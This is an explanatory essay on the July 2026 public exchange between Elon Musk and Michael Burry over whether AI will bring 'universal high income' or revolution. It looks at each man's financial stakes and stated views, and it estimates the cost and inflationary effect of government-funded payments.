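# Universal high income or "revolution first": the July 2026 exchange between Elon Musk and Michael Burry

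## What Musk and Burry said in July 2026

In the first week of July 2026, Elon Musk and Michael Burry disagreed in public about how artificial intelligence will affect the way people earn a living. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Burry is an investor who became famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, as retold in the film *The Big Short*. Musk predicted that machines would do all the work and everyone would be well off, while Burry predicted a revolution. Their posts, 22 words in total, raise the question of how people who live on wages will get an income if machines take over most paid work, and whether the political order will survive while they wait for one.

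### The exchange

The exchange began when Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who runs the investment firm Social Capital and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, posted an essay on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022. On 2 July Musk replied, "AI+Robots will be able to do everything, resulting in universal high income," and added, "Work will be optional." Burry answered Musk's post with "False" and "There will be revolution first."

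IBTimes UK's *'There Will Be Revolution First'* (2026) quotes Burry's sentence about revolution in its headline. The article, dated 7 July, reported that the two men had clashed "this week", so Burry must have replied between 2 and 7 July. The word "False" has weaker support. It comes from Ballan's *Universal High Income Sounds Wonderful Until You Ask Who Signs the Check* (2026), an opinion essay of 24 August, which places it before the sentence about revolution. Ballan was writing seven weeks later and arguing a position, but the part of the reply that both publications quote matches word for word, which is some reason to trust the rest.

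Accounts of the exchange barely mention Palihapitiya's essay. According to one second-hand account, it was about the falling cost of expertise, presumably meaning that AI lets people buy cheaply the knowledge they used to pay a lawyer or an engineer for. None of the July 2026 titles in his newsletter, which range from precious metals to cyberwarfare, concerns expertise, so he may have published the essay only on X.

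The prediction of universal high income is Musk's own. He had used the phrase since 2023 and brought it into this exchange in his reply. It would also be odd to credit Palihapitiya with it, because eight days earlier he had argued something close to the opposite. He told Axios that talk of an AI job apocalypse makes an "incredible headline" but ignores history. He argued that new tools have always let people multiply the number of things they do in a day, and will continue to. His rough estimate was that 35 daily tasks might become 300 over the next thousand years. When the interviewer, Dan Primack, imagined a robot doing a plumber's job, Palihapitiya asked who would run the plumbing business, or the robotics company. When Primack worried about his 15-year-old daughter's prospects, Palihapitiya asked whether he really expected her to be unemployed and "a ward of the state".

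Given how Palihapitiya talks about living on public money, he seems unlikely to have predicted government cheques for all. An essay about cheap expertise would fit the outlook he gave Axios well enough, since cheaper advice lets one person get more done. Musk went further in his reply, to a world in which nobody needs a job. This attribution to Musk is based on his wording and Palihapitiya's stated views, not on the text of the essay, and would have to change if the essay made the same forecast.

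### What each man stood to gain

All three men have money riding on what other people believe about AI.

Musk's largest financial interest here is Tesla. He held about 13% of its shares when Burry attacked the company's valuation at the end of November 2025, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's Tesla faces fresh criticism from 'Big Short' investor Michael Burry*. With that holding, each $100 billion increase in Tesla's market value makes Musk about $13 billion richer on paper. Tesla's pay package for him, worth up to $1 trillion, would give him more shares. The link to the July post is Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing for unsafe, repetitive or boring work. If robots really will do everything, a company that makes them could be worth far more than one that makes cars, and investors who expect this will pay more for Tesla shares now.

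IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Says Elon Musk is a 'Desperately Incentivized Futurist'* reported that SpaceX was considering a merger with Tesla, which would tie the two companies' fortunes together. Burry was commenting on those plans when he used the phrase in the headline, but he called Musk an American treasure in the same post.

Palihapitiya's stake is harder to measure. Axios calls him an AI investor, and in *Quick Essays*, a series on his firm's website, he refers to his co-founders at 8090, a software company. He also used to sponsor SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. Constantin (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya*, reports that Palihapitiya now calls his incentives in those deals "grossly misaligned".

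Burry, by contrast, had a financial interest in seeing Tesla and AI-related shares fall. On 1 July, the day before Musk's post, Burry used a newsletter to disclose bets against Tesla, the chip maker Nvidia, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, the machinery maker Caterpillar and a fund that holds semiconductor shares. Benzinga's *Michael Burry Hints His AI Bear Thesis Extends Beyond Tesla, Nvidia Shorts* (2026) quotes Burry calling the latest surge in AI spending "the beginning of the end". According to Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn*, Burry holds these positions through put options, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. A put option gains value as the share falls, and the most its owner can lose is the price paid for it. The main index of American chip shares dropped 6.3% on 1 July and another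 5.5% on 2 July, so at least some of Burry's bets were probably gaining on the day Musk posted.

Press figures for put options, including Burry's, tend to overstate the money at risk. In November 2025 Burry's fund, which has since closed, disclosed puts on 1 million Nvidia shares, and press reports valued the position at $187 million. That is $187 a share, roughly the full price of an Nvidia share at the time. The $187 million was therefore the value of the shares covered by the contracts, which cost a fraction of that amount.

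A similar confusion may explain earlier conflicting reports about Burry's position on Tesla. In a newsletter at the end of November 2025, Burry called the company "ridiculously overvalued" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry calls Tesla stock 'ridiculously overvalued'*, Fortune). Some coverage added that he was betting against the stock. Burry denied this and said that an older bet against Tesla had been worth $5 million, not $500 million (Jain, *Michael Burry Denies Reports That Said He Was Short Tesla*). On 2 December Bloomberg corrected its own story, *Michael Burry Calls Tesla 'Ridiculously Overvalued'* (2025), removing a reference to Fortune's report of a short position. By his own account Burry had no such bet in December, and he had one seven months later, so the denial does not conflict with the July disclosure.

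The quarrel also predates these positions. In November 2021, Burry publicly accused Musk of looking for reasons to sell Tesla shares (Morris, 2021, *The Big Short's Michael Burry suggests Elon Musk 'just wants to sell Tesla'*).

None of this settles who is right, because Musk's shareholding has no effect on whether machines will one day do all paid work. A stake does affect how much a listener can learn from the fact that somebody made a forecast. Suppose that a robot maker would predict a robot-run economy with a probability of 90% if the prediction were true and 80% if it were false, because the prediction helps to sell shares either way. Hearing it should then multiply the odds that it is true by 90/80, or 1.125. A listener who started at even odds would move to about 53%, which is a small increase. Musk's interest would count against the forecast only if he were more likely to make it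 when it was false, and there is no reason to think so. The sensible response is to disregard who made the forecast and look for other evidence.

By the same reasoning, remarks that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight. On Tesla's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Musk warned investors that production of Optimus would grow slowly, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Growth Warning* (2026). A chief executive has little to gain from saying that, so it is better evidence about the pace of robot production than the July post.

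Burry's positions may have shaped his beliefs, but they may just as easily have followed from them, since people who think a share is overpriced tend to bet against it. The bets also have little to do with revolution. Burry's published complaints about Tesla concern its price and its practice of paying staff in new shares, which he estimates reduces every other owner's stake by 3.6% a year. Put options usually expire within months or a few years, so contracts held in 2026 would earn Burry nothing from an uprising in 2040.

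The speakers' financial stakes also don't predict their forecasts very well. Musk and Palihapitiya both gain when AI companies prosper, but they disagree about whether people will still have jobs.

### The terms

Universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Most proposals set it near subsistence, low enough that most people would still want a wage. Universal high income, or UHI, is Musk's term for a payment or entitlement that would give everyone a comfortable or even affluent living. He has never set an amount. Ballan notes that Musk did not explain the difference between the two ideas when he contrasted them at a British summit on AI safety in 2023.

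Other writers have since blurred the distinction between universal basic income and universal high income. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* describes proposals for a universal basic income with a phrase that Musk had used about the high one. The philosopher Karl Widerquist, who has written on basic income for decades, treats Musk's idea as a contribution to the same debate. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he quotes a post of 16 April 2026 in which Musk proposed to deliver the high income "via checks issued by the Federal government". A government could therefore pay either income to everybody in the same way, and the difference is the size of the payment. A payment at subsistence level leaves most people needing a job. Only a much larger one could make work optional, meaning that nobody needs a wage to live well.

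"High income" has to mean high *real* income, which is income measured by what it buys. Large cheques would not count if prices rose just as fast. But someone whose pay stays at $50,000 while all prices halve has doubled their real income. Economists call a general fall in prices deflation. Musk's forecast of a comfortable life for everyone could therefore come true if people received more money, if the things they buy became very cheap, or if both happened to some degree.

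The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. If a country earns $100 and $60 goes to workers, the labour share is 60%. The other $40 goes to the owners of capital, meaning assets that produce income, including robots, chips, data centres and the companies that own them. Most people own little capital and live mainly on wages. If machines did all the work, the labour share could fall towards zero. The country might be far richer, but its income would go first to the machines' owners. Everyone else would need a share in that ownership, or a claim on its proceeds through taxes or some other arrangement.

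Burry did not define "revolution". A revolution is the overthrow of a political order by mass action. Riots, strikes and votes for protest parties fall short of that, even when they frighten a government into changing its policies. The distinction matters because unrest is much more common than revolution, and because Musk, as Fortune (2026) reported in January, had warned of a high universal income arriving together with social unrest. If Burry meant only unrest, the two men hardly disagree. The danger would be greatest in the transition, the years between large job losses from AI and any lasting system that replaces the lost wages.

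### Three claims to test

Musk made several predictions in his post, and Burry replied "False" without saying which of them he rejected. The word "first" in "There will be revolution first" makes this harder to tell because, read literally, it allows that something like Musk's world may come afterwards. If the predictions are judged separately, each man could be partly right.

1. **Machines will do everything.** This is full automation: machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cost belongs in the definition, because a robot that can fix a sink for ten times a plumber's fee will not replace the plumber. Musk wrote that machines "will be able to" do everything, which is a claim about ability, and businesses can take years to adopt what is already possible. The claim could also hold for office work long before it holds for plumbing.

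2. **This will give everyone a high income.** Musk's phrase was "resulting in", as if the income followed from the machines by itself. By Musk's own account in April it would need cheques from a government, and therefore a political decision to send them. "Everyone" is unclear as well. Ballan, who writes from Lebanon, points out that the American federal government pays Americans, and asks who would issue the cheque in Bangladesh or Kenya.

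3. **The change will come without a revolution first.** Musk did not write this. It is the assumption that Burry attacked, and it concerns the order of events as much as the events themselves.

The claims can come apart. Machines could do everything while their owners keep the proceeds. A revolution would not have to wait for full automation, since losing a third of all jobs in a few years might be enough to start one. Four outcomes are possible if the last two claims are set against each other:

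| What happens | Musk's post | Burry's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Universal high income, with no revolution before it | Right | Wrong |
| A revolution, then universal high income | Right about where things end up | Right about the order |
| A revolution, and no universal high income | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | Wrong | Right to say "False", wrong about revolution |

Neither post gives a date, which weakens both forecasts because they can never be conclusively proved wrong. Musk has said elsewhere that work will be optional within ten to twenty years, which implies roughly 2035 to 2045. Burry has given no comparable timeframe.

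Palihapitiya's interview with Axios points roughly to the outcome in the bottom row of the table. People would keep working, in jobs that AI had changed, and would need neither a universal high income nor a revolution.

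## The fuller case each man has made

Neither man gave reasons in his July posts, but both have explained their views of AI elsewhere. Musk has talked since 2016 about how to support people who lose their jobs to machines. Burry has written about AI mainly as an investor, so his views on chips, profits and machine reasoning are much easier to document than his views on revolution.

### How Musk's forecast changed

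Musk told the business channel CNBC in November 2016 that he expected automation to lead to a universal basic income, according to *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (Morris, 2016). He made the same prediction at a government summit in Dubai in February 2017. *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) reported that by November 2023 he had replaced "basic" with "high".

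Musk told the VivaTech conference in May 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job," according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Eliminate Our Need to Work at Jobs* (2024). He said people might still work as a hobby, and machines would supply whatever goods and services they wanted.

At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Having a job would then be like growing vegetables in the backyard when the shop sells them, he said. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, also quotes his guess that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough". His model was the Culture series, science fiction novels by Iain M. Banks about a society with superintelligent machines and no money.

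In January 2026 Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Moonshots*, asked Musk how the world could get universal high income instead of social unrest. Musk predicted both. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he said that so much change would frighten people, and that getting everything they wanted would mean their jobs no longer mattered. The unrest he described would therefore come from people who had enough to live on but whose work no longer mattered, rather than from people who had lost their wages and received nothing in return.

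Diamandis also asked how universal high income might work. "This is my intuition but I don't know how to do it," Musk replied, according to *A Plan for UHI (Universal High Income)* in Diamandis's newsletter, Metatrends. Musk sounded much surer three months later, in his April post proposing federal cheques, which he called "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces the rest of the post, in which Musk ruled out inflation because machines would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

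In February, Musk warned that the United States would certainly go bankrupt unless AI and robotics rescued the economy. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'* (Ma, 2026) reports his reasoning that interest on the $38.5 trillion national debt costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military does. This warning is consistent with a universal high income if the AI and robotics boom comes before the cheques. But people could lose their jobs well before the boom makes the cheques affordable for the government.

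In June Musk returned to the subject of money, telling Diamandis that AI and robots would make so much that they would "run out of things to do for humans". Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*, explains Musk's reasoning that output would outgrow the money supply, prices would fall, and eventually nobody would need a currency. SpaceX's stock market listing made Musk the first trillionaire that same week. When Diamandis asked whether money was losing its value just as Musk became so rich, Musk said, "Yeah, pretty much."

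*Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Musk told *The Economist* in July that money would not matter by 2036. Yet in the same interview he again suggested that the government could simply issue cheques. Asked whether unfunded payments would cause inflation, he said higher productivity could bring deflation instead, but he did not explain in detail how the system would work, according to it-daily's *Elon Musk*.

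On 29 September, Musk spoke to reporters outside the White House, beside President Trump. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that Musk called an age of abundance with a universal high income the most likely outcome, and promised everyone in the world better medical care than he has. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called. Musk replied that jobs "have always changed", and recalled that "computer" was once a job for people who calculated bank interest by hand.

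That reply is closer to Palihapitiya's view than to Musk's own. The human computers moved on to other paid work. If today's workers do the same, they will not need a universal high income, and the forecast that "none of us will have a job" is wrong. One answer to a heckler is weak evidence that Musk has changed his mind. Still, the reporter had asked how people without wages would get medical care, and Musk's answer did not mention the cheques.

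### Musk's argument, step by step

Together, Musk's statements since 2024 amount to an argument with five premises:

1. AI and robots will become able to do almost all digital and physical work.
2. They will then produce more goods and services than people can use.
3. Output will grow faster than the supply of money, so prices will fall.
4. The federal government can therefore send everyone large cheques without causing inflation.
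5. The government will send them.

**Conclusion:** everyone will have a high income, and nobody will need to work.

Musk has argued for the first four. The third and fourth depend on how fast output grows compared with the payments. He has not argued for the fifth, which the conclusion needs because a government that can afford to pay everyone may still choose not to. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about this step. She told Fortune that the people who gain from AI may ask afterwards, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?"

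Musk's predictions about money are also hard to reconcile with the cheques, since there is no point in sending people a lot of money if money will not matter. Both could happen if the cheques came during the transition and free goods came later, but his dates leave little time for that. In November 2025 he forecast that work would become optional between 2035 and 2045. If money were irrelevant by 2036, nobody would need a wage, so work would have to be optional by then, near the start of that range. The government would have about ten years to start the payments and raise them to a high income before they became pointless.

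Some things would stay scarce however many robots there were. Semafor joked that everyone would live in a penthouse under Musk's plan, but a building has only one top floor, and people would still need a way to decide who gets it, which is usually money. Ownership would matter too. Musk told Diamandis that his fortune "just represents some percentage ownership in companies", and the shareholders of those companies would still control the robots if dollars became worthless.

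Musk's plan lacks most of the details that would turn it into a policy. He has not said how much people would receive. He has said who would pay Americans but not who would pay anyone else, although he promised better medical care to the whole world. The American government would need a law from Congress to spend money on this scale, and he has not described one. He has given dates for the end of necessary work and the end of money, but has not said when the payments would start.

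Musk admitted that he did not know how to do it, and Diamandis took that as an invitation. He published a plan with Daniel Schreiber, the chief executive of the insurer Lemonade, that does name amounts. The basic version would give a couple with two children and no work an income between the 30th and 40th percentiles of today's households. A more ambitious version aims at about 120% of the median wage. The largest source of funds would be a sales tax that rises as AI makes goods cheaper to produce, keeping shop prices level. Shoppers would then not see the falling prices that Musk promises. If a $10 item became $3 cheaper to make, the government would collect the $3 as tax and the shopper would still pay $10.

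*The Economist* titled its video of the July interview "humans will no longer be in control in ten years". If that is Musk's view, a promise of government cheques in 2036 depends on whether the government still has the power to keep it. He told the magazine that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and that his "philosophical conclusion" is to "look on the bright side" (*The Economist*, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*). That is an attitude he has chosen, and it gives little indication of how probable he thinks the good outcome is.

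### Burry's view of AI

Burry made his fullest case in January 2026 in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argued mainly about whether the money going into chips and data centres would ever earn a return.

Burry started with the point that somebody has to buy AI. He wrote that spending grows at about the rate of the economy, 2% to 4% a year, and that economies have "arithmetically constrained pies". At those rates, total spending would be only 22% to 48% higher after ten years. In his example, AI replaces a $500 software licence with a $50 one. A company with 1,000 licences would save $450,000, and the software industry would lose that amount in sales. He therefore thought AI was more likely to shrink spending than to make it explode.

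Patel asked whether this was the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. The company could spend its $450,000 on something else, including software that nobody could afford to write before. Burry agreed that new markets emerge, but said they do so more slowly than "acutely incentivized futurists" believe. He later used nearly the same phrase about Musk.

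Burry's argument is a serious problem for investors who expect AI companies to earn trillions. It is a weaker objection to Musk, because it concerns how much money is spent, while Musk's claim concerns how many goods are produced. The company with the cheap licences spends 90% less on software, but it has the same software as before and $450,000 to spare. Similarly, an economy in which spending grew by 3% a year could supply far more goods each year if prices fell fast enough, as Musk predicts they will.

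Burry came close to granting part of Musk's case when he told a story about a department store Warren Buffett once owned. When a rival across the street installed an escalator, Buffett's store had to install one too, and neither gained an advantage. Burry expects most companies' spending on AI to end this way. Patel pointed out that the benefits would then go to customers, which sounded great to him, and Burry agreed that only the customers had gained from the escalators. If AI works like the escalator, it will make life better for anyone who can afford to shop, but the story doesn't cover how people would pay if AI had taken their jobs.

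In January Burry did not expect that to happen soon. Asked what would make him reconsider, he named autonomous AI agents "displacing millions of jobs at the biggest companies", and said this would shock him. He argued that the Industrial Revolution had affected work so much that governments expanded compulsory schooling to keep young people out of the labour market, and that AI had done nothing comparable. He did see a threat to the skilled trades, because a homeowner facing an $800 bill from a plumber might do the repair with help from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, instead. On catastrophic risks from more advanced AI, he wrote, "I figure humans will adapt."

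Burry was just as sceptical about robots. On 28 January Musk reposted a chart, apparently meant as satire, that showed AI improving slowly and then rapidly overtaking human intelligence. Burry replied, "cart before monkey robot people. No one has invented AI yet." Malik (2026), in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Putting 'Cart Before Monkey' With Optimus AI Hype*, takes this as a play on putting the cart before the horse, meaning that Musk was promoting human-like robots before anyone had built human-like intelligence. On Tesla's earnings call the same day, Musk predicted that the next Optimus would learn a task by watching a video, but admitted that the robot was "still in the R&D phase" and had done only basic tasks in Tesla's factories.

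Eight days after Musk's July post, Burry published a more technical objection in his newsletter. He argued that AI had made a "bad start" by learning language before it learned to reason. His example was Melville Ballard, a deaf man who is said to have reasoned deeply before he had any language. According to Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has AI valuation concerns*, Burry believes that companies have fallen into a "parameter trap". He argues that adding more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, makes the text more convincing without fixing the weakness in reasoning.

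Ballard's case is evidence that a person can reason without language, but it doesn't show that a machine trained on language cannot learn to reason. Patel pointed out in January that models could already solve difficult, open-ended problems in mathematics and coding, and they have become much stronger since. How a machine reaches its answer also matters little for the argument about jobs, because an employer will replace an accountant with software if the accounts are right and the software costs less. Burry's objection would count against full automation if he identified tasks that language-trained models will keep failing at, however large they get.

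By autumn, Burry worried most about the damage that financing AI could do. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reports that he wanted stock markets to "tank hard" for the good of humanity, so that OpenAI and Anthropic could not sell shares to the public. He predicted that the two companies would destroy trillions of dollars of capital and harm the wider economy.

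### Two readings of "revolution first"

These views help clarify what Burry meant by "first". He may have meant it literally, accepting that abundance might come, but only after an upheaval. Or he may have thought the whole forecast was wrong and used "first" as in "hell will freeze over first", where the speaker does not expect the other event to happen.

The second reading is somewhat more likely because it fits Burry's published views better. If he believes that no one has invented AI yet, and would be shocked to see agents displace millions of jobs, he has little reason to expect machines to do everything. The word "False" also fits the second reading, but Ballan's essay is the only source for that word, and the literal reading is more plausible without it. Burry could also have changed his mind between January and July.

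The choice of reading affects what would count as evidence for Burry. On the literal reading, rapid automation fits both men's forecasts, and they differ only about whether the change will be peaceful. On the other reading, rapid automation would count against Burry, while a long stall in AI would support his "False" without making a revolution more likely.

Burry has not said what would cause the revolution, and neither reading explains it. IBTimes UK summarised his reply as a warning of "potential societal upheaval" and linked the dispute to AI's impact on labour markets. Readers could reasonably guess that he expects people to lose their jobs and rise up, but he has not argued this. His other writing would equally support the guess that AI will disappoint, markets will crash and people will lose their savings.

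### Positions in between

Several other wealthy investors and executives have taken positions between Musk's and Burry's. Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor, agrees with Musk about the technology but adds a political condition missing from Musk's argument. He responded to the 2036 forecast by writing that money will stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In a 2024 essay, he argued that earlier inventions such as the internet amplified human brainpower, whereas AI replaces it and could eventually take most jobs in fields such as medicine, law and retail. He warned that without deliberate policy, a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. Lichtenberg reports that Khosla favours a universal basic income but does not predict that governments will introduce one.

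Musk thinks deflation makes the cheques affordable, while Khosla warns that it could deepen inequality. Debt is one reason it might. Someone who earns $50,000 and owes $200,000 on a house owes four years' pay. If prices and wages both halve, the debt is still $200,000 but now equals eight years' pay. Falling prices make people richer only if their incomes hold up, and in a world without wages that depends on the cheques. Khosla expects about five years of rising productivity and cost cutting, followed by a deflationary decade. That is a much rougher transition than Musk describes, though Khosla does not predict a revolution.

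Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used to support a universal basic income. In April 2026, Rogelberg reports, he told *The Atlantic* that he now preferred "collective ownership". The difference matters for Musk's fifth premise because a government can cut a payment in any year's budget, but it is harder to take away a share in a company once people own it. Someone would still have to persuade or compel the present owners to give up some of their shares.

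According to Ballan, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos argues that AI is more likely to cause a shortage of workers than mass unemployment, because it will free people to invent things that do not exist yet. Reason also argues that AI will not cause mass unemployment. It says Musk is probably right that AI will push prices down, but that regular payments to everyone would probably create some of the joblessness they are meant to relieve. If Bezos is right, most people will keep their wages and will not need Musk's cheques, and mass unemployment could not cause Burry's revolution.

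The investor Ray Dalio disagreed with Musk in practice by donating to new savings accounts for American children. He announced the donation in December 2025, after Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company, and Susan Dell had pledged $6.25 billion to the accounts, according to Common Dreams. HR Grapevine's *'All bets are off'* (2025) also reported Musk's reply that it was a nice gesture but that there would be no poverty in the future, and so no need to save.

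Saving makes sense even for someone who thinks Musk is probably right. He estimated at the time that work would not be optional for another 10 to 20 years, and many people would have little to live on if they lost a job before then. In a survey cited by Fortune, fewer than half of respondents could cover a $2,000 expense from their savings. A child born in 2025 will turn 18 in 2043, seven years after the date Musk has since given for money to stop mattering. The account could help to pay for a degree or a few months without work if he is wrong, and its owner will not need it if he is right.

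## What universal high income would cost, and whether issuing money could pay for it

Musk has set no amount for universal high income, so any estimate of its cost has to assume one. The median pay of American full-time workers is a reasonable choice. Half of them earn less, so a guaranteed income at this level would be comfortable by present standards, though hardly affluent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) puts the median at $1,232 a week before tax in the third quarter of 2026, or about $64,000 a year.

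The United States has about 270 million adults, a figure that can be worked out from *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) by Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper equates a payment of $12,000 to every adult with 11% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. American GDP was running at $29.5 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2024, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*, and 11% of that would cover about 270 million payments.

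### The annual bill

Paying $64,000 to 270 million people would cost about $17.3 trillion a year. Burns (2026), in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*, reports that the federal government collected $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and spent $7.40 trillion. The deficit of $1.99 trillion equalled 6.2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.1 trillion. A basic income of $12,000 would be far cheaper:

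| | Basic income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per adult | $12,000 | $64,000 |
| Total per year | $3.2 trillion | $17.3 trillion |
| Share of GDP | 10% | 54% |
| Share of federal revenue | 60% | 320% |

Cutting other programmes would not close the gap. Ending all government spending, including pensions, health care, defence and interest payments, would free up about $27,000 per adult, more than a quarter of which is borrowed.

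These are gross costs. Someone who receives $64,000 and pays $64,000 more in tax is no better off and costs the government nothing on balance. While most people still have jobs, the net transfer from richer to poorer would be much smaller than $17.3 trillion, but tax rates would have to be high enough to collect the gross amount. Under full automation, nearly all of the tax would fall on the owners of capital.

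The country already produces enough to give everyone $64,000, since GDP is about $119,000 per adult. But most of that income goes to people who work for it, and many of them would work less if they did not need a wage. Machines would have to make up for that lost work before they could increase total output.

### Growing into the payment

Growth makes a fixed payment easier to afford. If the payment always buys what $64,000 buys today, output must grow to 2.7 times its current size before the cost falls to 20% of GDP. That would take about 50 years at 2% annual growth, 10 years at 10% and 4 years at 30%. Even 20% of GDP is more than the roughly 17% that the federal government now collects for all purposes.

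Recent growth has been good but far below 10% a year. Output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If the 4.3% rate lasted, the payment would fall to 20% of GDP in about 24 years. For that to happen by 2036, the date by which Musk predicts money will not matter, growth would have to average about 10% a year. China came close to that rate for three decades after 1978, but it was adopting technology that richer countries already had. Reaching 20% by 2045, Musk's latest date for work becoming optional, would require growth of a little over 5% a year.

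This calculation keeps the payment fixed while the economy grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a basic income fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests linking it to output or to the total stock of capital. If the payment rose in line with GDP, universal high income would still cost 54% of GDP in 2076, the same share as in 2026.

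The choice between the two rules depends on what "high" means. Once output had grown 2.7 times, GDP per adult would be about $320,000. A person living on the fixed payment would be as well off as today's median worker but would receive only a fifth of that average. Musk's forecast would be right by the standards of 2026, although recipients might not feel rich.

### Issuing the money

Musk's answer to the cost is that the government can issue the money without causing inflation. The usual way to test such a claim is the equation of exchange, MV = PY:

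- M is the money stock, the number of dollars in existence.
- V is velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on newly produced goods and services.
- P is the price level.
- Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services produced.

Each side measures total spending, so the equation is true by definition. It yields a prediction only when combined with an assumption about velocity. If M grows by 20%, Y grows by 30% and V stays the same, the price level becomes 1.20/1.30, or about 0.92 times what it was, so prices fall by about 8% even though the government has issued a lot of money.

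So Musk is right that issuing money need not cause inflation if, as he wrote in April, output grows faster than the money supply. The difficulty is the size of the payment. M2, a common measure of the American money stock that includes cash, most bank deposits and retail money-market funds, was roughly $22 trillion at the end of 2025. One year of universal high income would cost 79% of that. If the government issued the whole amount and velocity did not change, output would have to grow by 79% in the first year to keep prices stable. With growth of 4.3%, prices would rise by 71%. With growth of 30%, which no large economy has achieved, they would still rise by 37%.

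Issuing the same $17.3 trillion each year would add a smaller percentage to the stock of money as the stock grew. The increase would be 44% in the second year and 10% in the tenth. By then the stock would be almost nine times its starting size, and output would have had to grow by an average of 24% a year to keep prices stable. That is much faster than the 10% a year that would bring the cost down to 20% of GDP. Issuing money for a smaller basic income of $12,000 would expand the stock by about 15% in the first year, and if output grew by 4.3%, prices would still rise by about 10%.

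Musk's best reply is that velocity could change. People who expect prices to fall have a reason to hold on to their money, which would lower velocity and absorb some of the new dollars. But at present growth rates, velocity would have to fall by 42% in a single year to offset the first year's payment. Velocity could also rise, since people who see prices rising tend to spend their money before it loses value.

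Musk's explanation for falling prices fits poorly with issuing money to fund the cheques. By Rogelberg's account of Musk's June argument, prices fall partly because the money supply stops growing once robots do the work. If the government paid everyone with newly issued money, the supply would grow faster than it ever has.

One economist replied to Musk's April post that the plan would bankrupt a government. The United States can always make its payments because it borrows in dollars and can issue them, so the harm from issuing the money would be inflation rather than bankruptcy. If it borrowed the money instead, its interest bill would rise. Burns reports that the federal debt has passed $40 trillion and that servicing it cost $1.36 trillion in fiscal 2026, a quarter of revenue. Borrowing another $17.3 trillion would increase the debt by about 43% in one year. Countries that owe dollars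 or share the euro could go bankrupt, because they cannot issue the currency they need.

### When the cheques or the job losses come first

The equation of exchange relates money to output in the same year, so the timing of each matters. If the cheques started in 2027 and the robots came a decade later, people would in the meantime have far more money to spend on roughly the same quantity of goods. After a 71% rise in prices, a $64,000 cheque would buy what about $37,000 buys today. The government could make up the loss with larger cheques, but it would have to issue even more money the next year, and prices would rise again.

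During the pandemic, the federal deficit reached $2.77 trillion in fiscal 2021 as the government paid for relief programmes, and consumer prices rose by about 9% in the year to June 2022. Supply problems and the war in Ukraine contributed to that rise, as well as the relief payments. But universal high income would cost six times as much as the 2021 deficit, every year.

There was no sign in late 2026 that abundance had begun to push prices down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that consumer prices rose 3.5% in the year to the third quarter, while median full-time pay rose 1.5%. The typical full-time worker's real pay therefore fell by about 2% while the economy grew. One year is too short to draw conclusions about AI, but it shows that rising national output doesn't guarantee higher real pay for the typical worker.

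If job losses instead came before both the cheques and the extra output, workers would be worse off but the cheques would be less inflationary. *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (2024) uses a computer model to study how a recession could reinforce itself as companies replace workers with AI, the workers have less to spend, and companies sell less and cut more jobs. The paper proposes that there may be a ratio of AI capital to labour beyond which this cycle continues unless the government keeps intervening. It also examines how many new jobs would be needed to prevent a fall in consumption if generative AI replaced 25% of current work.

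In such a slump, government payments would replace spending that had disappeared. If workers lost $3 trillion in wages and the owners of the machines saved the same amount in extra profits, the government could issue $3 trillion without raising total spending above its old level. The inflation figures above are based on people receiving the cheques on top of their wages, so they are too high for an economy in which most wages have gone.

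But once people had spent the new dollars, the money would end up with the companies that own the machines, and the government would have to issue more the following year. Prices could stay stable as long as the owners saved the money. If they spent it, they could bid up the price of anything that robots cannot make more of. The government could prevent this by taxing the money back, but then it would be paying for the cheques with taxes.

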